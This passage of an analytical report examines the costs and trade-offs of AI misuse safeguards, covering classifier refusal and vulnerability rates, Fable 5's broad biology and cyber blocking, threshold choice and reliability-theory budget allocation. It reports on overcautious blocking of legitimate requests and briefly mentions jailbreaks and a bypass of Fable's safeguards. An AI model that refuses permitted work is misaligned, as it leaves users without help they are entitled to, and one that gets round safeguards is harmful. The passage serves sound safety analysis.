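| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 | 0.54 |

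The production system beats the last generation on every measure, so a safer filter doesn't have to cost more, and a price quoted for a safeguard a year ago may be badly out of date. Compared with the two-stage cascade, the production system uses less computing but refuses more requests, so someone has to decide whether the savings justify the extra refusals. At the illustrative prices they do, by about $0.1 million a year. Computing is now so cheap that, at the same prices, over-refusal makes up about 93% of the production system's cost, and a developer who budgets only for computing would leave out nearly all of that cost.

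These comparisons are rough. The systems guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the last-generation system, Claude Opus 4 for the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. Cunningham and colleagues think the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, since earlier work had found that safety depends mainly on the classifier. They also changed the rewards and the test questions partway through, which could have affected how hard people tried and how often they succeeded.

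The vulnerability counts are also very small. If the production system were no safer than the last generation, which had 0.01871 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the expected number found in the red-teamers' roughly 198,000 queries would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, but the counts are too small to show how large it is. The table's rate for the two-stage cascade also excludes the universal jailbreaks that specialists outside the bounty programme found with a lot of effort and automated tools.

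Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the drop is about 32% compared with the last-generation system in the table, whose refusal rate was 0.073%.

Nor can a developer use the vulnerability rate as F, because the rate counts discoveries per query and F covers a misuser's whole attempt.

Google has reached a similar design for its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that checking every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. Their cascade uses a probe to settle the clear cases and calls a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the probe's score is uncertain. In tests on requests related to cyberattacks, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone while using about a fiftieth of the compute. The error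 bars are wide, so it is safer to treat the two as about equally accurate.

Better probe design also reduced development costs. Training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, but Kramár and colleagues found designs that did nearly as well on long prompts after training only on short ones.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so a security specialist would get false alarms about ten times as often as another programmer. The probe still missed 42% of the attacks that an automated red team had disguised, a problem they don't claim to have solved.

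### Claude Fable 5

With Fable 5, Anthropic publicly made a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it did not put a price on either. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only vetted organisations can use it. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

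Many of the false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic was most restrictive in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold Fable back until the classifiers were more precise, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The broad filter may well have sacrificed less usefulness than a delay, because a delay would have affected every user, whereas the filter mostly affected people who work with biology. The estimate of how much usefulness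 a safeguard sacrifices can therefore change considerably depending on whether the developer would otherwise have released the model without it or delayed the release.

The "less than 5%" figure can't be used directly in the over-refusal formula. It counts sessions, which may contain many requests, and it includes correct blocks. It is also an average over all users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam saw Fable refuse about 35% of its tasks.

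In the month before launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic was already paying their salaries, so the loss was the work they would otherwise have done.

Customers lost some privacy under a new rule that Anthropic would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, to help it detect complex attacks and reduce false positives. Anthropic promised to log any human access to the data and not to train on it. Even so, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because doing so would have exposed its private questions. By September, Anthropic had designed an alternative in which business customers store the data on cloud systems they control. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says this arrangement gives customers the same privacy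 as if nobody kept the data. More than 100 customers had helped develop it, which suggests that many businesses cared about privacy.

The US government imposed export controls on both models three days after the launch, having learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

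Anthropic's own tests suggest that the extra blocking added little direct safety, because many weaker models, including ones from other companies, could find the same software flaws. But the blocking would seem to have done more harm than good only if the comparison left out the suspension. If the new classifier helped end the export controls even a few days sooner, that alone could have justified a great many false alarms.

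In August, Anthropic added more detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now expect help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional research still went to the weaker model.

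Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic expected its changes to the cyber safeguards to reduce interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code, by about 60%. Part of the expected reduction came from a policy change that let users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them.

A classifier may block fewer harmless requests because it has become better at telling them from dangerous ones, or because the developer has decided to let more through. Only the second may reduce safety. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, and outside testing of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards found no critical jailbreak. But neither announcement gives miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can see how much usefulness Anthropic recovered but can't calculate how much risk it added, if any.

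False blocks remain a bigger problem in some fields than in others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the related models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, lists the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. They are biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs) and the development of advanced language models. Cybersecurity isn't on the list, which fits the Gemini results, since harmless security work and attacks can look much alike.

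Anthropic had also tried to limit false blocks by making safeguards invisible to users. At launch, it did this with the safeguards against using Fable to develop advanced language models. Invisible safeguards are harder for attackers to probe, so Anthropic could aim them more narrowly and trigger very few false positives. It later reversed the decision, saying in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that this "was the wrong tradeoff". A low false-block rate doesn't help much if users can't tell which answers the safeguard has affected. Their loss of confidence in the other answers should also count as lost usefulness, even though it is hard to measure.

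Anthropic has set up verification programmes for professionals whose work the filters block. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program is for biological research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had recently expanded both. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations can apply through the programmes to use Mythos 5.2 instead.

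Verification is a good way to help the small groups that over-refusal hurts most, but applicants spend time on paperwork, and some legitimate researchers won't qualify. It can also add to risk. In the running example, vetted users bypass the filter, and each new vetted account is one more that a misuser could steal or obtain by fraud. Suppose the developer adopted the stricter filter and then vetted so many people that V doubled from 0.01 to 0.02. The risk per attempt would rise by 0.00198, a quarter of the reduction from the stricter filter.

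### How strict the filter should be

Most filters calculate a score for each request or answer and block everything above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks and more harmless requests, so the developer wants the threshold that minimises the sum of two yearly costs:

(requests × loss per block × false-block rate) + (attempts × harm × Birnbaum importance of the filter × miss rate)

The first term is the over-refusal cost from the account. The second is the expected cost of attacks that get past the filter and cause harm. F is the miss rate, and "Harm" is the dollar cost of one harmful event. Birnbaum importance, which is 0.099 for the filter in the example, converts misses into harms. The risk from vetted accounts doesn't depend on how strict the filter is, so it doesn't affect the best threshold.

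The developer should keep tightening the filter as long as the next step saves more in expected harm than it costs in false blocks. With a billion requests and $1 per block, each percentage point of false blocks costs $10 million a year. Each percentage point of misses costs 0.0099 times the cost of one harm (10 × 0.099 × 0.01).

Option f needs one addition to the rule, because it costs $1 million in computing as well as $3 million in lost usefulness. It lowers F by 0.08, which prevents 10 × 0.099 × 0.08 = 0.0792 harms a year. It therefore pays once a harm costs more than

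$4 million / 0.0792 = about $51 million

If the developer could get the same improvement by moving the threshold of its current filter, with no extra computing, the break-even point would be about $38 million.

A successful attack with a dangerous pathogen could cost far more than $51 million, so a developer worried about that harm wouldn't need a precise figure to justify f. For a harm in the tens of millions, such as a moderately serious cyberattack, f may or may not be justified. That also depends on the number of attempts, which experts tend to disagree about. With one attempt a year instead of ten, the break-even point would rise to about $505 million.

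The best level of strictness also depends on the other safeguards. If the developer has bought option b, the stronger external bottleneck, more of the misusers who get past the filter fail later. The filter's Birnbaum importance drops from 0.099 to 0.0495, so f prevents only 0.0396 harms a year and is worth its cost only if each harm costs at least about $101 million. Identity verification would have the same effect, because it halves the number of misusers who reach the filter. A developer should therefore consider loosening its filter when it adds safeguards elsewhere and tightening it when it loses one.

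Even an excellent filter can be too strict. Suppose a harm costs $51 million and f is in place, so F is 0.02. Eliminating the remaining misses would be worth only about $1 million a year, so the developer shouldn't accept more than another 0.1 percentage points of false blocks to do so.

Kramár and colleagues used a rule of this kind to set their thresholds, with weights in place of dollar amounts. They minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. So they treated a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as ten times as bad as a percentage point of missed attacks. This can be reasonable because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a percentage point of false alarms affects a very large number of people. At the volumes in the invented example,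 a ten-to-one weighting would be right for a harm costing roughly $100 million.

The weight of 2 doesn't necessarily mean caring less about each security specialist. If there is fewer than one harmless security question for every 25 ordinary prompts, the weights imply a higher cost for each wrongly flagged security question than for each wrongly flagged ordinary prompt. People can check this because the weights are written down. A developer that picks a threshold by feel also puts an implicit weight on harm, but nobody can check it.

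A developer that doesn't want to price harm can instead set a ceiling on risk and block as little as possible while staying within it. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested ways of doing this with models that return a score meant as a probability. They used six datasets, four of them about moderation or safety. If the scores were accurate, a developer could cap the share of harmful items among those it allows at 5% by blocking everything that scores 0.05 or more. In practice, taking the scores at face value broke the ceiling in roughly half of the cases. A slightly better method, choosing the threshold that looked acceptable on a sample of labelled examples, also broke it in roughly half.

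A statistical test reduced such failures to 7.8%. The test starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it step by step, each time calculating how likely the results on the labelled sample would be if the true risk were above the ceiling. It stops as soon as that probability exceeds 10%, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the system blocks everything.

This method accounts for uncertainty better, but it would work poorly for rare catastrophic misuse. In Messoudi and Mansar's datasets, the system was supposed to catch about half of the items, and the lowest ceiling they tried was 5%. To show with the same test that fewer than one in a million allowed requests was harmful, a developer would need about 2.3 million labelled requests below the threshold, none of them harmful. The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, but misusers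 have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

Whichever method the developer uses, a single threshold for all requests is wasteful, because the loss per block and the danger of a miss both vary with the type of request. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use" (work that could serve attackers or defenders), low-risk dual use, and benign tasks such as debugging. When Fable 5 returned in July, the company aimed to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and to allow most of the rest. The strictness rule supports this approach, because blocking a request hardly changes the probability of harm if a misuser can get the same help elsewhere. The filter's Birnbaum importance for such requests is therefore close to zero, and almost any loss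 to legitimate users outweighs the benefit of blocking them.

Blocking defenders can also raise risk directly. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A filter that stops people from finding and fixing flaws in their own software leaves those flaws for attackers to exploit. Over-refusal therefore belongs in the risk calculation as well as the cost estimate.

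In the running example, this effect would appear as an increase in B, the external bottleneck's failure probability. For example, the stricter filter might block some of the scientists who work on DNA order screening, making screening worse. With f in place, each percentage point added to B raises the risk per attempt by about 0.0002. B would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.6 to cancel the benefit of f, which seems unlikely for a barrier that doesn't depend much on the model. The danger is more serious in cybersecurity, because defenders may be using the same model to find and repair the flaws that attackers are looking for.

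## Ranking safeguards by risk reduction per unit of cost

Each option in the running example now has an effect and a price, so the developer can divide one by the other:

ratio = reduction in risk per attempt / cost

When an option changes only one failure, its risk reduction per million dollars equals that failure's Birnbaum importance times the drop in its probability per million dollars. The stricter filter cuts F by 8 percentage points for $4 million, or 2 points per million, so it reduces risk by 0.099 × 0.02 = 0.00198 per million dollars. The table, like the rest of the example, is illustrative.

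| Option | Cost, $ million a year | Birnbaum importance | Points of failure removed per $ million | Ratio | Cost per harm prevented, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f: stricter filter | 4 | 0.099 | 2.0 | 0.00198 | 51 |
| a: identity verification | 3 | 0.0198 | 8.3 | 0.00165 | 61 |
| v: hardened vetted accounts | 1 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.00152 | 66 |
| b: stronger external bottleneck | 6 | 0.0595 | 1.7 | 0.00099 | 101 |

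The last column assumes 10 attempts a year, and its first entry is the break-even value from setting the filter's strictness. Vetted accounts have by far the highest Birnbaum importance, but spending changes V very little. The account check has much lower importance but responds much more to spending. These differences nearly cancel, so a and v are close.

Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) reports that many ranking formulas in use subtract costs instead of dividing by them, and that some ignore costs. Either mistake would lead the developer to a worse choice here. Ranking by risk reduction alone gives the order f, b, a, v. A budget of 10 then goes on f and b, which leave a risk of 0.00199 per attempt, although f, a and v together cost 8 and leave 0.00140. Subtracting costs gives the same order if a harm costs $1 billion, because b's net benefit of $53.5 million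 a year is higher than a's $46.5 million and v's $14.2 million. Subtraction is a good way to test whether an option is worth buying at all, but a poor way to rank options that compete for a limited budget.

### Cost-based importance measures

The importance measures that include cost differ in which costs they count. Wu and Coolen (2013), in *A cost-based importance measure for system components*, start from Birnbaum importance but replace the system's reliability with C(t), the expected cost of maintaining the system over a period t:

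importance of component k = −∂C(t) / ∂R_k(t)

Here R_k(t) is the component's reliability over the period, and the minus sign makes the measure positive when better reliability saves money. C(t) covers the cost of repairing failed components and the losses when the whole system goes down.

Their case study covers a 600-kilowatt wind turbine over four years. Birnbaum importance ranks the main shaft first, followed by the generator and the gearbox. If crews repair every failure immediately, the cost-based measure ranks the gearbox first and the main shaft third. A gearbox failure costs about £144,000 in repairs and lost operation, compared with about £56,000 for the main shaft.

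C(t) leaves out the cost of making a component more reliable, which is the cost that matters most to somebody buying safeguards. Wu and Coolen list it as a separate kind of cost, say that earlier work had already dealt with it, and include it only as an extension. Suppose that a harm costs $51 million and that a barrier's failure costs nothing unless harm follows. The expected loss is then 10 × 51 × Q, so every failure's score is 510 times its Birnbaum importance and the ranking is the same as before.

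The scores can still be used to value each reduction. At this value of harm, lowering V by one percentage point is worth about $0.97 million a year, and lowering F by one point is worth about $0.50 million. Option f costs $0.50 million per point, so it roughly breaks even, while option v costs $1.25 million per point, which is more than the reduction is worth.

A later variant supplies the missing price. *System Reliability Allocation and Optimization Based on Generalized Birnbaum Importance Measure* (2019) builds its measure on the relation between a component's cost and its reliability. In the notation of Si and colleagues, who include it in their review, it is

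∂R_s/∂c_i = (∂R_s/∂P_i) × (∂P_i/∂c_i)

where R_s is the system's reliability, P_i the component's reliability and c_i the component's cost. The first factor on the right is Birnbaum importance, and the other is the reliability gained per extra dollar. This is the developer's ratio for a very small purchase. The variant is meant for components whose reliability can't take every value from 0 to 1, which is the perfect-filter problem again.

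A derivative with respect to cost requires a smooth curve, and most safeguards don't have one. The developer can buy identity verification or not, but there is no version that costs $1 more and keeps out slightly more people. Liu, Wang and Si (2024), in *Solving algorithm design for the cost minimization reliability optimization model*, name this as a limitation of existing cost-based measures. They also object that those measures include only the effect of reliability on total cost, not the constraints a solution has to meet. Their measure works whether or not the derivative exists, and it accounts for the effect on the constraints. They designed it for finding the cheapest system that meets a requirement rather than for spending a fixed budget.

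These formulas are also easy to get wrong. Alla, Pahuja and Lather (2015), in *Risk Based Ranking Using Component Cost Importance Measure*, checked a cost-related measure published in 2011 and found that its general definition differed from the one used in the calculations, and that the derivatives for most components were inexact or faulty. With a tree as small as the developer's, it is simpler and safer to recalculate the top event's probability with each option in place and divide the reduction by the option's price.

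### How much dividing by cost can gain

Many organisations rank risks without looking at cost. They score each risk with a formula such as probability × impact, or threat × vulnerability × consequence, and deal with the highest scores first. Commercial risk management software often includes such formulas.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets to Expensive Risk‐Reduction*, simulated how well this works when the budget is limited. He chose conditions that favoured the formulas. Their inputs were statistically independent and uniformly distributed, and funding one opportunity to reduce risk did not change what another would achieve. He then compared the risk reduction from following each formula with the maximum possible on the same budget.

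At worst, the simple formulas achieved 60% of the best possible reduction, though Cox limits this figure to "our simple simulations". An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% at every budget except the smallest, which paid for very few of the options. The running example can also produce a large shortfall. If the developer ranks failures by Fussell-Vesely importance, the external bottleneck comes first. With a budget of 7 million, the developer spends 6 million on b, can't afford f or a with the remaining million, and spends it on v. Together b and v reduce risk by 0.00671 per attempt, which is 71% of the 0.0095 that f and v would have achieved for 5 million.

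The exception for small budgets probably has to do with options being indivisible. The money left over hardly matters when a budget covers fifty purchases, but it can be a third of the total when the budget covers only two.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that options don't interact. If an option reduces risk by the same amount whatever else is bought, the developer can sort the list once and buy from the top. Cox's simulations are therefore good evidence for dividing by cost, but they are not evidence that sorting once is enough when safeguards guard the same route.

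### Substitutes and complements

In the example, sorting the options only once fails at a budget of $7 million a year. The initial ratios rank the options f, a, v, b, so the developer buys f and a, which uses the whole budget and leaves a residual risk of 0.00299. Buying f and v would have cost $5 million a year and left a residual risk of 0.0024, so sorting once costs $2 million a year more and leaves 25% more risk.

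The remedy is to recalculate the ratios after each purchase. Si and colleagues describe this as the usual procedure for improving a system with importance measures: rank the components, improve the top one, check the remaining budget, and rank again. Computer scientists call it greedy selection because the buyer takes whatever looks best at each step.

| Option | Ratio at the start | After f | After f and v | After f, v and a |
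| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 0.00198 | bought | bought | bought |
| a | 0.00165 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | bought |
| v | 0.00152 | 0.00158 | bought | bought |
| b | 0.00099 | 0.00033 | 0.00020 | 0.00012 |

The order is now f, v, a, b. With a budget of 7, the developer stops at f and v. With the stricter filter, identity verification is worth a fifth as much, so preventing one more harm with it would cost about $303 million instead of $61 million. The value of v rises slightly.

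The fixed list gets worse as more options act on the same route. Suppose the developer could buy a further filter upgrade, also for $4 million, that cuts F by 80% on top of whatever f achieves. Its initial ratio would be the same as f's, so the fixed list would rank it above both a and v. Once f is in place, though, the upgrade would save 0.00158 per attempt, the same as v, which costs a quarter as much.

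Reliability theory has a measure for such effects, called joint reliability importance. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, explain how to read its sign. If it is negative, one component matters less when the other is working, and the two are substitutes. If it is positive, one component matters more when the other is working, and they are complements. For options that each change one failure, it also gives the size of the interaction:

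saving from both − sum of separate savings = joint importance × change in one failure × change in the other

For the filter and the account check, joint importance is −B × (1 − V) = −0.198. Multiplying this by the changes of 0.08 and 0.25 gives −0.00396, the whole shortfall from buying f and a together. For the filter and the vetted accounts, joint importance is A × B = 0.1, and multiplying this by the changes of 0.08 and 0.008 gives a bonus of 0.000064.

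The signs follow from how the barriers are arranged. In *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, Dewan and Jain found that the joint importance of every kind of pair of components is non-negative, except when both belong to the same parallel block. A parallel block is a set of backups that works as long as any one of them works. The account check and the filter are backups because either one is enough to stop a misuser on the ordinary route, so layers on the same route are substitutes. The two routes are in series because the developer keeps help from the misuser only if both are closed, so safeguards on different routes are complements.

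Every misuser has to get past the external bottleneck, whichever route they take, so b is a substitute for all three other options. Its risk reduction per unit of cost therefore falls with every purchase in the table. Correlated failures can change these figures.

Even with recalculation, ranking safeguards by risk reduction per unit of cost can miss the best portfolio. With a budget of 11, the developer buys f, v and a for 8, which leaves a residual risk of 0.00140 and too little money for b, which costs 6. Buying f, v and b would cost exactly 11 and leave a residual risk of 0.00120. After buying f and v, the developer has 6 left, enough for a or b but not both. Safeguard a reduces risk by 0.00100 for 3, while b reduces it by 0.00120 for 6. The ranking favors a, which would be the right choice if the remaining 3 could buy a further reduction at a similar rate, but no other safeguard is available.

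Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens to the unspent money. Moving from f, v, a to f, v, b costs $3 million more and prevents another 0.002 harms a year, which is $1.5 billion per harm prevented. A developer who can spend the $3 million on another danger may well be right to choose f, v, a, but one whose budget lapses at the end of the year should buy b instead of a.

The greedy rule finds the best portfolio in the example at every whole-million budget up to 10, but misses it at 11, 12 and 13. With a budget of 11, a developer who ranked safeguards by Birnbaum importance and ignored cost would buy the best portfolio, v, f and b, but only by luck. With a budget of 4, the same developer would buy v and a, leaving a risk of 0.00539, even though f alone costs 4 and would leave a risk of 0.00398.

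### What greedy selection guarantees

Mathematicians have worked out how far behind the best portfolio greedy selection can fall, provided that returns diminish. Write g(S) for the risk reduction from a portfolio S. The condition, called submodularity, is that for any option x

g(S with x) − g(S) ≥ g(T with x) − g(T)

whenever T contains everything in S and neither contains x. In words, an option never saves more when added to a larger portfolio than when added to a smaller one inside it. The guarantees also require that buying more never increases risk.

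If returns diminish and all options cost the same, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible risk reduction. Suppose every option costs $1 million, the budget is $10 million, and the developer's purchases so far reduce risk by less than the best portfolio would. Adding all ten options in the best portfolio would close this gap. Because returns diminish, their individual risk reductions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one option must close a tenth of it or more. The developer buys the option that reduces risk most, so each purchase leaves at most nine-tenths of the gap. After ten purchases, at most 0.9^10, or 35%, of the original gap remains. With more, smaller purchases, this bound approaches 1/e, or 37%. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*, note that no method with a manageable running time can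 guarantee more than 63% for submodular problems in general.

With unequal costs, the same argument works per dollar, but only until an option from the best portfolio no longer fits in the remaining budget. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-option example, which could be put in dollars as follows. The budget is $10 million. One option costs all of it and removes 50% of the risk, or 5% per million. The other costs $100,000 and removes 1%, or 10% per million. A developer following the greedy rule buys the small option first, can no longer afford the large one, and gets a fiftieth of the possible reduction. Making the small option even smaller can bring that fraction arbitrarily close to zero, so the plain ratio rule doesn't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible reduction.

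Two changes to the algorithm restore one:

- **Compare with the best single option.** The developer runs the greedy rule, then checks whether any one affordable option would reduce risk more than the whole greedy portfolio, and takes the better of the two. Tang and colleagues prove that this achieves at least 40.5% of the best reduction. Papers had long cited a figure of about 39% whose original proof was flawed. By combining another team's lower limit with an upper limit of their own, Kulik and colleagues place the true worst case between 42.7% and 42.95%.
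- **Try every small starting set.** The developer takes each affordable set of up to two options in turn, fills the rest of the budget by the greedy rule, and keeps the best result. Kulik and colleagues prove that this brings the guarantee back to 63%. An earlier version needed starting sets of up to three, which takes longer.

At a budget of 11, comparing with the best single option doesn't help the developer in the example, because f alone is much worse than f, v and a together. Trying different starting sets does help, because a developer who starts from f and b then spends the last million on v and gets the best portfolio. With four options, the developer can simply check all 16 portfolios. With 30 options, there are more than a billion portfolios but only 466 starting sets.

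Even a 63% guarantee is weak for a safety decision, because it applies to the risk removed and not to the risk that remains. At a budget of 11, the best portfolio removes 90% of the original risk and leaves 0.0012 per attempt. A method that achieved only 63% of this reduction would leave 0.0051 per attempt, more than four times as much.

In practice greedy selection usually does far better than its worst case. In the example it achieves 98% of the best reduction at a budget of 11. A developer who didn't know the best portfolio could still tell that this result was good by calculating an upper limit on the best reduction. Tang and colleagues show how to calculate such a limit for a given problem, and in tests on viral marketing in social networks their limit was tight. A cruder limit is enough here, because no portfolio can reduce risk by more than the 0.0112 that all four options achieve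 together. Options f, v and a reduce it by 0.0105, so they achieve at least 94% of the best possible reduction at a budget of 11.

Safeguards that complement each other violate the condition. The running example violates it slightly, because v reduces risk by 0.00152 when bought alone and by 0.00158 when bought after f. None of the guarantees formally applies, but the violation is too small to change any of the choices above. It is small because the two routes rarely both work in the same attempt.

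The violation can be large when each route usually works. In another invented system, two routes each work in 90% of attempts, so a misuser gets help with probability 0.99. Closing one route costs $5 million and lowers this only to 0.9, because most misusers can use the other. Closing both lowers it to zero. A smaller measure costs $1 million and cuts whatever risk remains by 5%. With a budget of $10 million, the greedy developer buys the smaller measure first, because it lowers the probability by 0.0495 per million dollars, compared with 0.018 for closing a route. The developer then closes one route and has $4 million left, which isn't enough to close the other. These purchases remove 14% of the risk, but closing both routes would have removed all of it within the same budget. The best single option removes only 9%, so choosing the better of that option and the greedy portfolio doesn't help.

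Starting from every pair would find the answer here, because one of the pairs is the two closures. It would fail with four such routes and a budget of 20, because after closing any two, the developer would again see little benefit in closing just one more and would buy the small measure. A developer who knows that several routes are open can avoid this by listing the closures as one option with a combined price and comparing that option with the others.

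## Meeting a risk target at the lowest cost

With a fixed budget, the developer reduces risk as much as the money allows. A regulator, or the developer's own safety policy, might instead set a maximum risk and leave the developer to find the cheapest way of meeting it. Engineers call this reliability allocation. They start from the reliability the whole system needs and work out how reliable each part must be.

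Suppose the target in the running example is a risk of 0.0024 per attempt (an illustrative figure, like the others). If the developer leaves the external bottleneck's failure probability at 0.2, meeting the target requires that misusers get help in at most 0.0024 / 0.2 = 0.012 of attempts. They currently get it in 0.05 of attempts through ordinary accounts and in 0.01 through vetted ones. The developer has to decide how to divide the 0.012 between the two routes.

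### Dividing a target between routes

*MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military handbook on reliability, describes several ways to divide a target. Most assume a series system, in which every part has to work. The two routes form such a system because both have to stay closed.

Equal apportionment gives every part the same target. With n parts in series, each needs a reliability equal to the nth root of the system's, so a radio link that must work with probability 0.729 needs a transmitter, receiver and coder that each work with probability 0.9. Under this method, the developer would allow each route about 0.006. To meet that target, the ordinary route needs both the stricter filter (f) and identity verification (a), and the vetted route needs hardened accounts (v), for a total of $8 million a year. The main objection in the handbook is that the method sets equal targets without considering how hard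 each one is to reach.

The ARINC method, named after the company Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated, sets each part's target in proportion to its existing failure rate. A part that causes half of today's failures gets half of the permitted ones, so every part has to improve by the same proportion. In the handbook's example, three subsystems fail 3, 1 and 4 times per thousand hours, and the system may fail only 5 times, so each rate must fall by 37.5%. Under this method, the developer would allow the ordinary route 0.01 and the vetted route 0.002, an 80% cut in each. Options f and v together achieve exactly these cuts for $5 million, and no cheaper portfolio meets the target.

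That result is luck, because the weights don't include prices. If v cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the method would still select f and v for $14 million, although f and the stronger external bottleneck (b) would meet the target for $10 million. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025) points out that the method also needs failure data from similar systems. The method assumes constant failure rates too, but a filter's failure rate can jump the day somebody posts a jailbreak.

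Engineers without failure data can use ratings to set a target for each part of a system. They score each part from 1 to 10 for intricacy, immaturity of the technology, running time and harshness of the environment, then multiply the four scores. Parts with higher products get more lenient targets. *MIL-HDBK-338B* calls this the feasibility-of-objectives technique. In one example, a guidance system gets 32% of the permitted failures and the structure around it gets about 8%.

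The minimum-effort method raises the weakest parts to a common level and leaves the rest alone. For example, three parts with reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 work together with probability 0.612. To reach a target of 0.70, the method raises the two weaker parts to 0.882 and leaves the third unchanged. It assumes that a given improvement takes the same effort in every part. For the developer, it gives the same answer as equal apportionment because both routes currently exceed 0.006.

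Starting with the weakest part makes sense in a series system because that part has the highest Birnbaum importance. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Importance and Optimized Reliability Allocation (Analytical)*, a software vendor's reference guide, illustrates this with three parts whose reliabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The weakest part's importance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the strongest part's is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

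The advice is backwards for layers on the same route. Harm then requires every layer to fail, so lowering a layer's chance of failure by one percentage point reduces risk most in the layer that already fails least. In the running example, this reduces risk five times as much in the filter as in the account check, so a developer who applied the series rule would start with the wrong layer. *Extension of Minimum Effort Method for Non‐Series‐Parallel Systems* (1989) noted that the method worked only for series systems and extended it to more general ones.

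Cost-minimising allocation uses a cost curve for each part instead of assuming equal effort. ReliaSoft recommends building the curves from real cost data. For users without such data, its software supplies a default curve in which cost rises exponentially as the part approaches its maximum achievable reliability. How fast it rises depends on a "feasibility" rating, which ReliaSoft acknowledges is subjective. The default curve has no units, so it can show where to put effort but not how much money to budget.

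| Method | Inputs, besides the target | How it divides the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal apportionment | Number of parts | Same target for every part |
| Weighting by failure rates | Current failure rates | Same proportional improvement for every part |
| Minimum effort | Current reliabilities, and an effort curve that all parts share | Raises the weakest parts to a common level |
| Cost-minimising | A cost curve, current reliability and achievable limit for each part | Lowest total cost |

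### The cheapest split between layers

Suppose harm occurs only if n independent layers all fail. Layer i fails with probability q_i, and holding it there costs c_i(q_i) a year. The developer wants to

minimise c_1(q_1) + … + c_n(q_n), subject to q_1 × … × q_n = T

where T is the target. Cutting one layer's failure probability by 1% and letting another's rise by 1% leaves the product practically unchanged. If the cut costs less than the relaxation saves, the developer should make the swap, and should keep swapping until no pair of layers offers a saving. At the cheapest split, then, a further 1% cut costs the same in every layer. In calculus terms,

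−q_1 × c_1′(q_1) = … = −q_n × c_n′(q_n) = λ

where c_i′ is the slope of the cost curve and λ is the cost of tightening the whole target by a small proportion, divided by that proportion. The condition picks out the cheapest split if each successive proportional cut in a layer costs more than the last, and if no layer has reached its limit.

A separate example, also invented, has three layers. Holding a layer's failure probability to q costs k/q million dollars a year, where k is 0.1 for the first layer, 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the third. The target for the joint failure probability is 0.001.

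For this curve, −q × c′(q) equals k/q, which is the layer's cost. So the cheapest split spends the same amount, λ, on every layer, and q_i = k_i / λ. Multiplying the three q_i gives 0.008 / λ³ = 0.001, so λ = 2.

| Layer | k | Cheapest q | Cost | Equal q | Cost | Cost of a further 1% cut from equal q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
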